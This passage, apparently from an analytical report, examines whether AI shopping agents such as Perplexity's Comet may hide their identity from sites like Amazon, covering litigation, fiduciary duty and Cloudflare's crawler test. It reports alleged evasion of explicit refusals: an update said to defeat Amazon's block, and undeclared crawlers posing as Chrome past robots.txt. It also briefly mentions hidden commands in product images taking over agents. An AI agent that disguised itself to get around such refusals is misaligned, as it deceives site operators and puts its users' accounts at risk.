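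*New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced low limits for anonymous requests to Wikimedia's APIs, the interfaces that programs use to fetch its data, and higher limits for programs that identify themselves. About a third of API requests were unidentified at the time. Bots that Wikipedia's volunteers have approved are exempt, and companies that need very large amounts of data can pay for a separate service. Disclosure is voluntary, since anonymous programs can still use the APIs at the lower limit.

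That arrangement is fair, and it rewards disclosure without requiring it. It would be harder to use on ordinary web pages. Programs make most API requests, so a low limit for anonymous visitors inconveniences few people, but almost everyone who reads a newspaper's website does so in a browser without identifying themselves, so the same limit would inconvenience many readers. Limits also don't replace advertising income, which was most of the loss in the worked example.

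### When an agent opens fewer pages than its user

The figure of 200 pages in the example is also open to challenge. A customer reordering batteries might have looked through 15 pages, while her agent finds them in three. A chatbot's fetcher also puts less load on the site per page, because it usually downloads only the text. For narrow tasks like these, an undisclosed agent may well put less load on a site than its user would, in which case the complaint about load fails. The complaint about advertising remains, because the customer would have seen the advertisements on all 15 pages.

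When a task involves comparing options, an agent tends to request more pages than a person would. A person stops when another page isn't worth her time, but an extra page requested by an agent takes almost none of its user's time. Users may also give agents tasks they would never have done themselves. Someone who would have checked a flight's price once before booking can have an agent check it every hour for a week, which makes 168 visits, spaced too far apart to trigger a rate limit.

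Agent operators could replace much of this guesswork by publishing how many pages their agents open for common tasks. Site operators can already count the pages that ChatGPT Agent opens, because it signs its requests. They can't do this for Comet without first working out which of their customers are using it.

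## Whether concealment serves the user or the agent's operator

The non-profit Tor Project develops Tor, and the charity NV Access makes NVDA, the most widely used free screen reader. Neither has a business that depends on what its users do online. Most AI agents, by contrast, are commercial services whose models run on the operator's servers. Perplexity defends its customers' right to choose an assistant, but it also has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells them one.

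That alone doesn't discredit the defence. JAWS, another leading screen reader, is a commercial product, and its users have the same reasons as NVDA's users not to disclose that they use it. The defence depends on whether the user chose the concealment for her own purposes or the operator chose it for its own, and four questions help to tell which.

1. Who decided that the agent wouldn't identify itself, and can the user change this?
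2. Who gains from the concealment?
3. Who bears the cost if the site operator discovers it?
4. What data does the agent operator receive?

Tor does well on all four criteria. People install Tor Browser to hide, and they can open another browser when they don't want to. They get the privacy and also the inconvenience when a site blocks them, but they can see when that happens. No single relay's operator can see both who they are and what they read.

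### Who decides

People usually install Comet for help with errands. They can turn the assistant off or block it on particular websites, according to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*, so they decide whether it shops at Amazon. But Perplexity chose Comet's User-Agent string and refused when Amazon asked it to identify the agent. The company doesn't appear to document any setting that lets users identify the agent themselves. The AI Agent Index lists Comet as closed source, so users can't easily add one.

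The ACLU describes Comet's agent as a tool that works on the user's behalf and with her consent. She has certainly consented to the task, but "the user's choice" describes her decision to use Comet much better than it describes the concealment. Similarly, a tenant who hires a removal firm hasn't chosen to have its driver use the residents' entrance, which the building closes to movers. If the building fines her for it, she will wish the driver had asked her first.

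ChatGPT Agent identifies itself by signing its requests with OpenAI's private key, so OpenAI chose disclosure on its users' behalf, just as Perplexity chose concealment on behalf of its own users.

### Who gains

A customer who wants to buy batteries from Amazon without searching for them herself benefits when her agent can access the site, and so does Perplexity. PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court that the assistant distinguishes Comet from other browsers, and that losing Amazon would cripple the browser in its most important use. Customers who left would probably not return, even if Perplexity later won the case.

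The user's interests can still differ from the operator's. Perplexity makes the same decision about concealment for all its users, but some have more to lose than others. A woman who runs a small business through her Amazon account and keeps years of invoices there might well prefer to shop by hand rather than risk the account to save perhaps ten minutes a week. Someone with a new, empty account might happily take the chance.

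The interests of the user and the operator could also differ at a shop that admits agents only if they identify themselves. The user would lose nothing if the agent did so, but the operator might prefer that it didn't, because identification would let the shop count visits from the operator's agents and start charging for them.

Disclosure can also benefit an operator while harming the user. OpenAI wants merchants to sell through ChatGPT, which gives it a reason to be open with them. But a merchant may then turn away an agent, which hurts the customer using it.

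### Who bears the cost

Amazon discovered Comet's agent. Kaba dates the discovery to shortly before early August 2025, within about a month of the browser's launch. Other sites could discover it too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Comet on a Mac consistently reported larger font settings than Atlas, Claude and Browser Use.

Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. According to PPC Land's account of Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that these conditions bind its customers and that Perplexity isn't a party to them. So when Comet shops without identifying its agent, the customer may be breaking an agreement with Amazon, even though Perplexity decided on the concealment.

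The obvious penalty is a suspended account. There seems to be no published case of Amazon suspending a customer for using Comet, and Perplexity told the court that Amazon had no evidence that any customer had complained about the agent. The risk may therefore be small, but customers can't weigh it if they don't know about it.

Refunds are mostly safe, because the order is in the customer's own account and she can return the goods as usual. But if a seller refuses a return and she says that her agent ordered the wrong thing, Amazon's records will show that she placed the order. To explain the mistake, she has to admit that she used an undisclosed agent. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* warns that workplace auditors will likewise attribute an agent's actions to the employee whose login it used.

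The appeals court's finding that the user accesses the site helped Perplexity. But in comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Suing its own customers would be bad business for Amazon, though. The judges also worried about exposing ordinary people to criminal liability, so a prosecution seems unlikely in the states that court covers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on agents under the anti-hacking law, and judges elsewhere may disagree.

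Perplexity also faces legal risk. It has been in court since November 2025, and it considered an injunction serious enough to ask that Amazon post a $1 billion bond. But it took that risk after Amazon had complained to it directly, while most of its customers received no such warning.

ChatGPT Agent conceals much less, at least from sites that check its signature. A site operator who doesn't want it can refuse it at once and has less reason to punish the user later. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, whereas Comet carries on once started. But Perplexity told the appeals court that purchases through Comet do need extra authorisation from the customer. Comet may have changed, or the two accounts may concern different actions. Either way, a customer who approves a $15 order hasn't approved how the agent presents itself to the shop.

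### What the operator receives

Comet's agent relies on Perplexity's servers to decide what to do next. According to EFF and its co-signatories, the assistant may send those servers the user's instructions, information about the page on the user's screen and any browsing history that seems relevant. PPC Land reports that the assistant sends the page as an encrypted screenshot or a copy of its code. Perplexity says, according to the same report, that it uses the screenshots and code only to do the task and fix software errors, and deletes them within 30 days.

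Those are real limits, but a customer's own Amazon pages show her past orders and her address. Perplexity's description also covers only the assistant, and a browser can send its maker data in other ways. Kaba claims that Perplexity's terms and privacy notice give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. He was writing as Amazon's lawyer, and companies often reserve rights they don't use. The terms could allow Perplexity to collect passwords even though its software currently keeps them on the user's machine.

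OpenAI can learn even more from ChatGPT Agent, because the whole browser runs on its servers. Every page the agent opens passes through them, along with the cookies that keep the user logged in. An agent can therefore identify itself to websites and still expose its user's browsing data to its operator.

Hiding the agent doesn't hide the user from the shop either. *SPILLage* (2026) tested three commercial agents on ten shopping requests that contained plenty of personal background. Atlas and Brave's agent used only the details the task needed, but Comet passed irrelevant personal information to shopping sites, including Amazon. The test was small, but it shows that an agent can conceal itself from a shop while revealing more about its user than she would have.

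### Srinivas on profiles and advertising

In April 2025, before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, its chief executive Aravind Srinivas said on the TBPN podcast that one reason for building a browser was that "we want to get data even outside the app to better understand you". He said that people's questions to a chatbot are often about work, whereas their purchases and hotels reveal more about them (Slashdot, *Perplexity CEO Says Its Browser Will Track Everything Users Do Online*, excerpting TechCrunch's report). It's FOSS quotes him as saying that Perplexity planned to "use all the context to build a better user profile" and might show ads in its Discover feed. He also thought that people would trust sponsored content if it was personal enough, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s Comet browser will track users for hyperpersonalized ads, sponsored content*.

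Srinivas replied that TechCrunch had taken him out of context. According to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Upcoming Browser Plans to Track Your Entire Digital Life*, he said he had been answering a hypothetical question about what relevant advertising would require. He said users would be able to choose between no memory, memory without ads and memory with ads, and he ruled out the last for the foreseeable future.

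In late 2025, Perplexity began removing ads from its search service, and it now relies on subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine*. An executive explained that ads make users doubt every answer. But the executive said only that ads weren't worth focusing on "right now", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*, and TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) calls the halt temporary.

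The remarks are evidence of a motive, but they don't show that Comet builds advertising profiles. If it did, Perplexity would gain from getting the agent into as many shops as possible, even when a visit did little for the customer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns of this sort of conflict, in which an agent uses confidential information for marketing or to train new models that the user never asked for. In March 2026 a proposed class action accused Perplexity of letting Meta and Google see its users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). The allegation concerns the company's search engine and is so far unproven.

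### Cutting the link to the server

Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer isn't the only one shopping, because Comet depends on Perplexity's servers. He told the appeals court that if someone cut the connection to those servers while the agent was buying a twelve-pack, the agent would stop, though it should carry on if the customer were doing the shopping.

Rescorla, writing on Educated Guesswork, agrees that the agent would stop if its link to Perplexity's servers were cut, but doesn't think this shows much. Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons. It could instead ship a smaller model inside Comet, and the agent would then keep shopping without the link. He doubts that Amazon would be any happier with that.

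Even a model running on the customer's own computer wouldn't necessarily put the customer in control. Rescorla points out that Perplexity could still replace the model or its standing instructions through a software update. So where the model runs doesn't determine who is responsible for what the agent does.

He then considers the opposite case, a browser that contains no AI but that its maker uses as a relay, sending requests to websites through the customer's computer. The traffic comes from her home, but most engineers would say the maker is visiting the sites. The maker of an agentic browser could use it the same way, because it carries out commands that arrive from a server. Normally a model writes these commands in response to the user's request, but nothing technical stops the company from writing its own.

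For example, a company that operates a browsing agent might want to know what a shop charges in different parts of the country. It could have 10,000 of its customers' browsers each open three extra product pages while fetching batteries. Every request would come from a real customer's home and account, so the shop would have great difficulty spotting the survey. The concealment would serve only the company, while the customers risked their accounts. Rescorla doesn't accuse Perplexity of anything like this. Comet shows the user a log of the agent's steps, and outside researchers can examine what a browser sends, so a company that tried this might well get caught.

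Courts may have to look for a similar line. Goldman compares Comet with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also relayed their requests through its own IP addresses to avoid blocks. He expects courts to examine how much an agent's provider does for its users and to treat the provider as the one acting once it does enough, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough.

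These cases suggest asking who each request is for. When a user asks Comet to find batteries and it opens a page to look for them, she is effectively the one shopping, wherever the model runs. The visit is therefore hers, but she didn't necessarily choose to conceal that an agent made it.

### Why a commercial operator may still be loyal

Perplexity can reply that people routinely leave this kind of decision to browser makers. Hardly anyone chooses a User-Agent string. Brave and Vivaldi send Chrome's without asking each user, and most of their users would probably approve. A company can also make money by serving its customers well, and Perplexity's dependence on subscriptions gives it a reason to. Even Eyeo, which earns its revenue from the Acceptable Ads it lets through, makes a product that removes many ads its users dislike.

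W3C TAG, the technical advisers who drafted W3C's text on user agents, says a user agent must put its user's interests above its maker's, but can charge for its services if the price is fair and the user agreed to it beforehand. The group thinks browser makers have stayed fairly honest partly because users can switch, researchers publicise bad behaviour, and many of the engineers believe in serving users. It warns that this belief may not survive unless browser makers who abandon it also lose customers.

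Sending data to a server isn't in itself disloyal to the user. Firefox's AI assistant infers a user's interests from her browsing, by default on Mozilla's servers. Mozilla promises in its *Smart Window Privacy Notice* not to keep this information there after processing it, and the resulting "memories" stay on her device and expire.

These safeguards work less well for concealment. A user soon notices if her browser displays pages badly, but she may never notice how its agent identifies itself to websites, and so may never think of switching. Switching is also harder for some people than for others. W3C's *Privacy Principles* note that some people are less able to resist an imbalance of power, and a disabled customer who relies on one agent to shop is in a weak position to object to its maker's choices.

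### Telling the user and letting her decide

A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of her own, as a trustee must, and human agents owe this duty to the people they act for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the concern that a company could give an AI agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A human agent who followed such instructions would breach her duty. Agency law also covers dealings with outsiders, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that much depends on what they know about the relationship between the agent and the person she acts for. The usual problem is an agent who doesn't reveal whom she works for. Comet presents the opposite problem, since Amazon knows who the customer is but doesn't know that an agent is acting for her.

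Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies offering AI assistants can become fiduciaries through the way they design them. An assistant that presents itself as acting for its user invites her to rely on it, and she comes to do so after months of using it and sharing personal details. The company then owes her four duties. Loyalty forbids it to sacrifice her interests to its own, though it may still make a profit. Care requires it to look for harms she can't detect herself. Good faith limits the reasons for which it may change the product, and candour requires it to tell her the facts she needs to protect herself.

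Candour matters most for Comet. A customer needs to know that Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, that Comet won't do so, and that Amazon could hold this against her. Perplexity could tell her the first time she sends the agent to a site with such a rule. She could then have the agent identify itself, continue without identifying it, or shop by hand. Asking once per site would also satisfy W3C TAG, which wants explanations to appear when they help, but not so often that they distract.

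Lange gives the example of a trustee who puts a client's money into a venture from which she personally profits. She has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest influenced a decision she was supposed to make for the client. Perplexity likewise has a commercial interest in Comet's concealment, so Lange's objection applies even though no customer is known to have lost an account. Perplexity should therefore let the customer decide whether Comet conceals itself.

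Lange's conditions may not cover someone who tries Comet once, and he notes that critics of similar proposals for online platforms doubt that anyone could enforce them at that scale. But the case for asking the customer doesn't depend on his whole theory, because anyone who takes a risk with someone else's account should normally ask first, whether or not a court would call them a fiduciary.

A Comet customer's fully informed consent would settle only what Perplexity owes her. It wouldn't release Perplexity from whatever it owes Amazon, just as a client can let his lawyer keep quiet about something but can't authorise the lawyer to lie to a judge.

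### An open-source agent with a disclosure switch

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free agent whose code anyone can inspect, and the model runs on the user's own machine. The agent asks the user on her first visit to a shop whether to add "AI agent" to its User-Agent string, and she can change her answer later.

This agent does about as well on the four questions as Tor. The user decides whether to disclose, gets any benefit and knowingly accepts the drawbacks. The volunteer receives no data and couldn't secretly use her browser for his own purposes, provided somebody checks his updates. Lange excludes models that people run themselves from his framework, and the main reason for worrying about a fiduciary doesn't apply here.

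If the agent hid by default and the option sat deep in a settings menu, most people would never find it, and the volunteer would in effect have decided for them. Running a model at home also takes a decent computer, and a smaller model may make more mistakes. A commercial operator could offer the same switch without requiring users to run a model at home. Vivaldi already lets desktop users choose which browser brand it reports in some requests, and Perplexity could offer its customers a similar choice. Many who want to shop at Amazon would probably choose to stay hidden, and Perplexity could then accurately say that the concealment was their choice.

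None of this would satisfy the shop, because the volunteer's agent can open as many pages as Comet and skip the same sponsored products. Commands hidden in a product photo can still take it over. If it ticks "I am not a robot", it misleads the site operator just as much as a commercial agent would. In some ways the shop is worse off, because it can write to Perplexity but not to everyone who has downloaded a free program, and ticket touts can download it too.

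The switch also makes the user more responsible. A Comet customer who never knew that her agent didn't identify itself has a good excuse if Amazon complains. But if she reads that a shop wants agents to identify themselves and tells hers not to, she has to defend that decision.

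## Explicit refusals and the attempt to get round them

Most site operators have never said whether they allow AI agents, but Amazon has told Perplexity several times that it doesn't want Comet's agent in its store. The agent has kept shopping there. Much of the long court record in the dispute consists of allegations, and the judges have so far ruled on a narrower question than whether the agent should be there.

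### From the first request to the injunction

In November 2024, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop placing "Buy with Pro" orders through Perplexity's own accounts, and Perplexity agreed. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping and later broke that agreement by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. If the agreement covered only orders placed through Perplexity's own accounts, Comet didn't break it, because Comet shops in the customer's account.

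Amazon also told Perplexity, both before and after Comet launched in July 2025, that Perplexity's AI products wouldn't be allowed in the store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion.

In August 2025, Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon alleges that it then put up a technical barrier against the agent, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to Comet that got past it. Changing a product to defeat a particular block is more serious than leaving out a label. The timing alone doesn't prove that Perplexity made the update for that purpose, since browser makers often release updates.

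On 31 October Amazon's lawyers threatened to sue, and Amazon said publicly that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to "remove Amazon from the Comet experience". Amazon had also said that a distinct User-Agent string would let it block Perplexity's agent. Perplexity therefore had good reason to think that the agent would be blocked if it identified itself, although a shop can in principle ask agents to identify themselves and still let them in.

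Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

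On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* reports that she thought Amazon was likely to win. According to Weld (2026), in *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*, the appeals court had paused her order by 17 March, so Comet's customers could keep using the agent while Perplexity appealed.

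### Who "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, cancelled the injunction. Their opinion, by Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., begins with who can violate the CFAA. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word covers people and companies. In a passage that McCarthy quotes, the opinion calls Comet's agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Under the statute, therefore, only Perplexity or the customer could be accessing Amazon's computers.

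To decide between them, the judges used a definition from the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, in which access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers send instructions to the customer's browser but never contact Amazon's servers directly, so the judges held that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's computers.

The judges also cited the rule of lenity, under which courts should read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Comet's shopping were unauthorised access, ordinary customers who helped Perplexity do it might be committing crimes, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

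The judges reached the same result under the Californian law, although its definition of access is broader and includes "causing input to" a computer. This reasoning is less convincing, because Perplexity's instructions arguably do cause the browser to send input to Amazon. They answered that the law still concerns whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, which they said was the user.

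They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online, they considered a degraded shopping experience a fairly abstract harm, since customers would blame the assistant they had chosen to use, and they found only limited evidence of a security risk. This weakens Amazon's stated reasons for refusing the agent. But Amazon had to show harm serious enough to justify an order before trial, and its failure to do so doesn't prove the agent is safe.

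### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under two laws. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Ropes & Gray mention breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property, which can include computers). Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That claim is too broad, because other laws may still apply and other agents work differently.

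ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and those servers contact the shop. The judges' reasoning depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting the shop, so it may not protect OpenAI. An agent that identifies itself could therefore have less legal protection than one that hides, because of where its browser runs. OpenAI is less likely to need the protection, though, since a shop can recognise ChatGPT Agent by its signature and block it.

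The judges also didn't rule on whether Comet's agent should identify itself. A CFAA violation requires both access and a lack of authorisation. Because the judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed anything, they didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal had removed Perplexity's authorisation, or whether leaving out the label was honest.

### Amazon's next steps

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which agents enter their secure systems and are best placed to guard against what the agents might do, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

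Amazon then rewrote its complaint. It now alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This could matter a lot, because the judges limited their ruling to the facts in the record before them. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. According to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026), by 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. This means only that those claims could succeed if Amazon proves its allegations.

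In September, Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, saying that Muse's access would breach the terms Amazon's customers had agreed to, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*. The appeals court had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users, and Amazon is doing that here. Those terms also allow Amazon to block an agent that doesn't identify itself, or to act against the customer's account, according to a summary on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms.

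Muse seems to respect the refusal. When The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* tested it after the block, Muse declined to shop on Amazon, though it also called the ban unfair. Walmart and Best Buy allow outside agents, so a customer who wants an agent to buy her batteries can send it there.

Some retailers complain that Amazon's Buy for Me agent visited their websites uninvited, but Amazon says it removes any who ask. If so, Amazon treats silence as permission but accepts a refusal. This is a lower standard than the openness it demands of Perplexity, but Perplexity doesn't meet even this standard at Amazon's store.

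### Power Ventures and hiQ

The Ninth Circuit had already considered an explicit refusal in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures, whose website let people manage several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, Power Ventures entered their Facebook accounts and sent messages from them. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but it switched addresses and carried on. In 2016 the court held that its access after the letter was unauthorised, even though the users still consented.

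The judges in that case imagined a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe deposit box. He turns up at the bank with a shotgun, and the bank throws him out and bans him. His friend's permission to open the box doesn't entitle him to go back in.

If Power Ventures was like the man with the shotgun, Perplexity seems to be too. The judges in Amazon's case avoided that conclusion by pointing out that the earlier court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. They therefore didn't have to reject the view that a company can refuse a visitor its customer has invited.

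The bank's refusal is easy to accept because the man brought a shotgun. If the bank had banned him for bringing his own pen, we would feel differently about his going back. The example shows that a customer's permission isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that every refusal is reasonable.

LinkedIn's refusal had less legal effect in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave, and LinkedIn sent it a letter telling it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data isn't access "without authorization". Anyone can open such a page without a password, so there is no permission for the site to refuse.

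But hiQ still lost. Ropes & Gray explain that the trial court found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake ones, and that hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. The user agreement protected public pages that anti-hacking law did not. Comet shops behind a login, where the argument from *hiQ* is weakest, but its customers use their own real accounts rather than fake ones.

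### The publishers' claim and two replies

News/Media Alliance and other supporters of Amazon think a refusal should be decisive. In their view, Perplexity lost any authorisation it might have had once Amazon told it to keep out, and couldn't regain it by sending an agent that looked like an ordinary customer. Amazon's failure to recognise the agent would not count as permission.

This seems right about what Amazon permitted. If Amazon admits Comet's agent only because it can't tell the agent from a person, it hasn't agreed to admit the agent. The customer may still have the right to send the agent, but Amazon's failure to notice it doesn't give her that right.

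Perplexity replies that it isn't a party to Amazon's terms, which is fair as a point of contract law. A camera maker isn't bound by a museum's rule against photography, and it doesn't have to check every museum's rules before selling a camera. But a company can help other people break a rule that doesn't bind it, and Perplexity is more involved than a camera maker. It runs the service each visit depends on, and Amazon has told it directly that it doesn't want those visits. If the allegation about the update is true, Perplexity also did the equivalent of redesigning the camera to get it past one museum's guards.

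The other reply is Rescorla's, that a site shouldn't choose its visitors' software. EFF warn that enforcing such choices by law could threaten research. For example, researchers sometimes create test accounts with different races or genders to check whether a housing site treats people equally. Under Judge Chesney's approach, EFF argue, a company that disliked the research could make it criminal by sending the researchers a letter. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about journalists.

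That is a powerful objection to criminal penalties, but a refusal can still carry moral weight, because many wrong acts aren't crimes. The objection does show that a refusal can be outweighed, as when researchers can test for discrimination only in secret. A customer who uses Comet to buy batteries has no comparable reason to ignore a refusal.

In comments on McCarthy, Eric Goldman says he thinks it would be bad if every site put up contractual barriers and people had to research their right to visit. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes, since Amazon made them clear. He expects site operators to claim too much whenever the law gives them this power, and doubts that there are easy answers.

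### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity's crawlers

Cloudflare, like Amazon, accused Perplexity of getting round a refusal in August 2025. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its named programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. To test this, Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and added robots.txt files that disallowed all bots. It reported that when its staff asked Perplexity's chatbot about the sites, they got detailed answers about their content.

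Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, an undeclared one posing as Chrome on a Mac fetched the pages instead, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared program and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no disguised requests afterwards. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

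Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted someone else's traffic as Perplexity's. It said the millions of requests came from BrowserBase, which rents cloud browsers to many customers, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that robots.txt is meant for crawlers that collect pages in bulk, whereas its fetcher opens a page because somebody has just asked a question about it.

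If Perplexity's figure is right, the company made at most 1.5% of the undeclared requests, and Cloudflare badly overstated the problem. But a mistake about network-wide traffic wouldn't explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites. Perplexity's spokesman said Cloudflare's screenshots showed that no content had been accessed, which contradicts Cloudflare's account. Cloudflare sells protection against bots and published the test itself, so an independent repeat of it would be better evidence than either company's word. The comparison with ChatGPT still makes Cloudflare's account more credible, because it shows that a chatbot could stop when it met the same refusal.

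The argument about robots.txt has some force where a site has only a general rule for bots. A newspaper that wrote the rule years ago to keep out bulk collectors may not have meant to stop a program that opens one article for one reader. But Cloudflare's customers had also blocked Perplexity-User, the program Perplexity uses for such requests, so they had refused the kind of visit the company was defending.

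### Refusals of ad blockers, Tor and screen readers

People who use ad blockers, Tor or screen readers sometimes meet refusals too. A publisher refuses a reader if it withholds an article until she turns off her ad blocker, but not if it only shows a request that she can close before reading on. If her filter list disables the page's check for ad blockers, she gets the article on terms that the publisher has rejected, much as a Comet customer gets her batteries. Many people do this, so ad blocking is a precedent for overriding a refusal.

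The precedent for bypassing a publisher's barriers to ad blockers is weaker than the one for ordinary ad blocking. The German judges who accepted ad blocking in 2018 left open whether a blocker may do this. Readers' control over their own screens is not enough to justify it, because the publisher is deciding whether to send the article at all.

A Tor user whose exit relay is blocked can ask Tor Browser for a new route and try again. This often works, since Khattak and colleagues found no popular site that blocked every relay. Changing routes to get past a block is evasion, but sites often block a relay because someone else sent spam through it, and they may have no objection to this user or to Tor.

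If a site operator has deliberately blocked all of Tor, a user who gets in through a relay missing from the blocklist overrides a refusal. A defender of agents can cite that user as a precedent, but not the Tor Project, because it publishes its relays' addresses.

Websites rarely announce that they refuse screen readers, and many couldn't lawfully do so. But some publishers have sold e-books with digital locks that stop software from reading them aloud. American copyright rules let blind readers deliberately override this refusal by breaking the lock on a book they have lawfully obtained. The exception exists because disabled people otherwise couldn't read what they had paid for, and campaigners won it by asking for it openly. It supports a similar exemption for blind customers who can't use an online shop without an AI agent.

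### Refusing a person, a tool or a purpose

Suppose a museum bans a man who slashed a painting, and also bans tripods and commercial photography. The man can't visit without breaking his ban. Someone with a tripod can leave it in the cloakroom. A photographer working for a postcard company can bring in the same camera as the tourists, and the guards may not be able to tell her from them.

Amazon's refusal of Comet is like the ban on tripods, in that the customer remains welcome and can buy the batteries herself. Losing her choice of assistant is a much smaller loss than being shut out of the shop, though Perplexity and its allies tend to describe the refusal as if it excluded her when they say Amazon is denying people that choice. A customer who can't use the pages without an agent is in effect shut out, so she has a stronger complaint.

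A ban on a tool can also be unreasonable. The museum may ban tripods because people trip over them, but it would have no good reason to ban contact lenses, which affect only what the wearer sees. An agent that summarises reviews on the customer's screen is like the contact lenses, while one that places orders is like the tripod. Amazon's refusal covers both, so it may be too broad, but that would justify ignoring it only for the summaries.

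A refusal based on purpose is the hardest to enforce. In *Van Buren*, a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't break the CFAA. Purpose can still matter morally, as it plainly did in that case. It counts in favour of the ordinary Comet customer, who comes to Amazon to shop, as Amazon wants customers to do, but not in favour of a ticket tout or someone who sends an agent to copy a newspaper's archive.

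### When a known refusal makes silence deceptive

Meza, the prospective juror, committed perjury by staying silent, because he knew what his silence would mean and had a duty to answer. With Comet, Perplexity and the customer each meet only one of these conditions. Perplexity knows that Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but never agreed to Amazon's terms. The customer agreed to them when she opened her account but has probably never read the rule. It is hard to say that either is lying by leaving out the label.

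This changes if the customer learns about the rule and sends an unlabelled agent anyway. She then knows what Amazon has asked for and has agreed to provide it. If she relies on Amazon mistaking the agent's visit for one she makes by hand, her silence is deceptive in much the same way as Meza's. She might still have an excuse, such as a disability that Amazon won't accommodate, but she can no longer say she simply didn't mention the agent.

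Perplexity has an odd defence against the charge of deceit, which is that it has been open about its policy. It told Amazon that it wouldn't label the agent and defended that decision in public. This openness made each unlabelled visit less misleading, because Amazon can't reasonably take a missing label to mean that no agent is present, just as a journalist can't take "no comment" to mean that a story is false.

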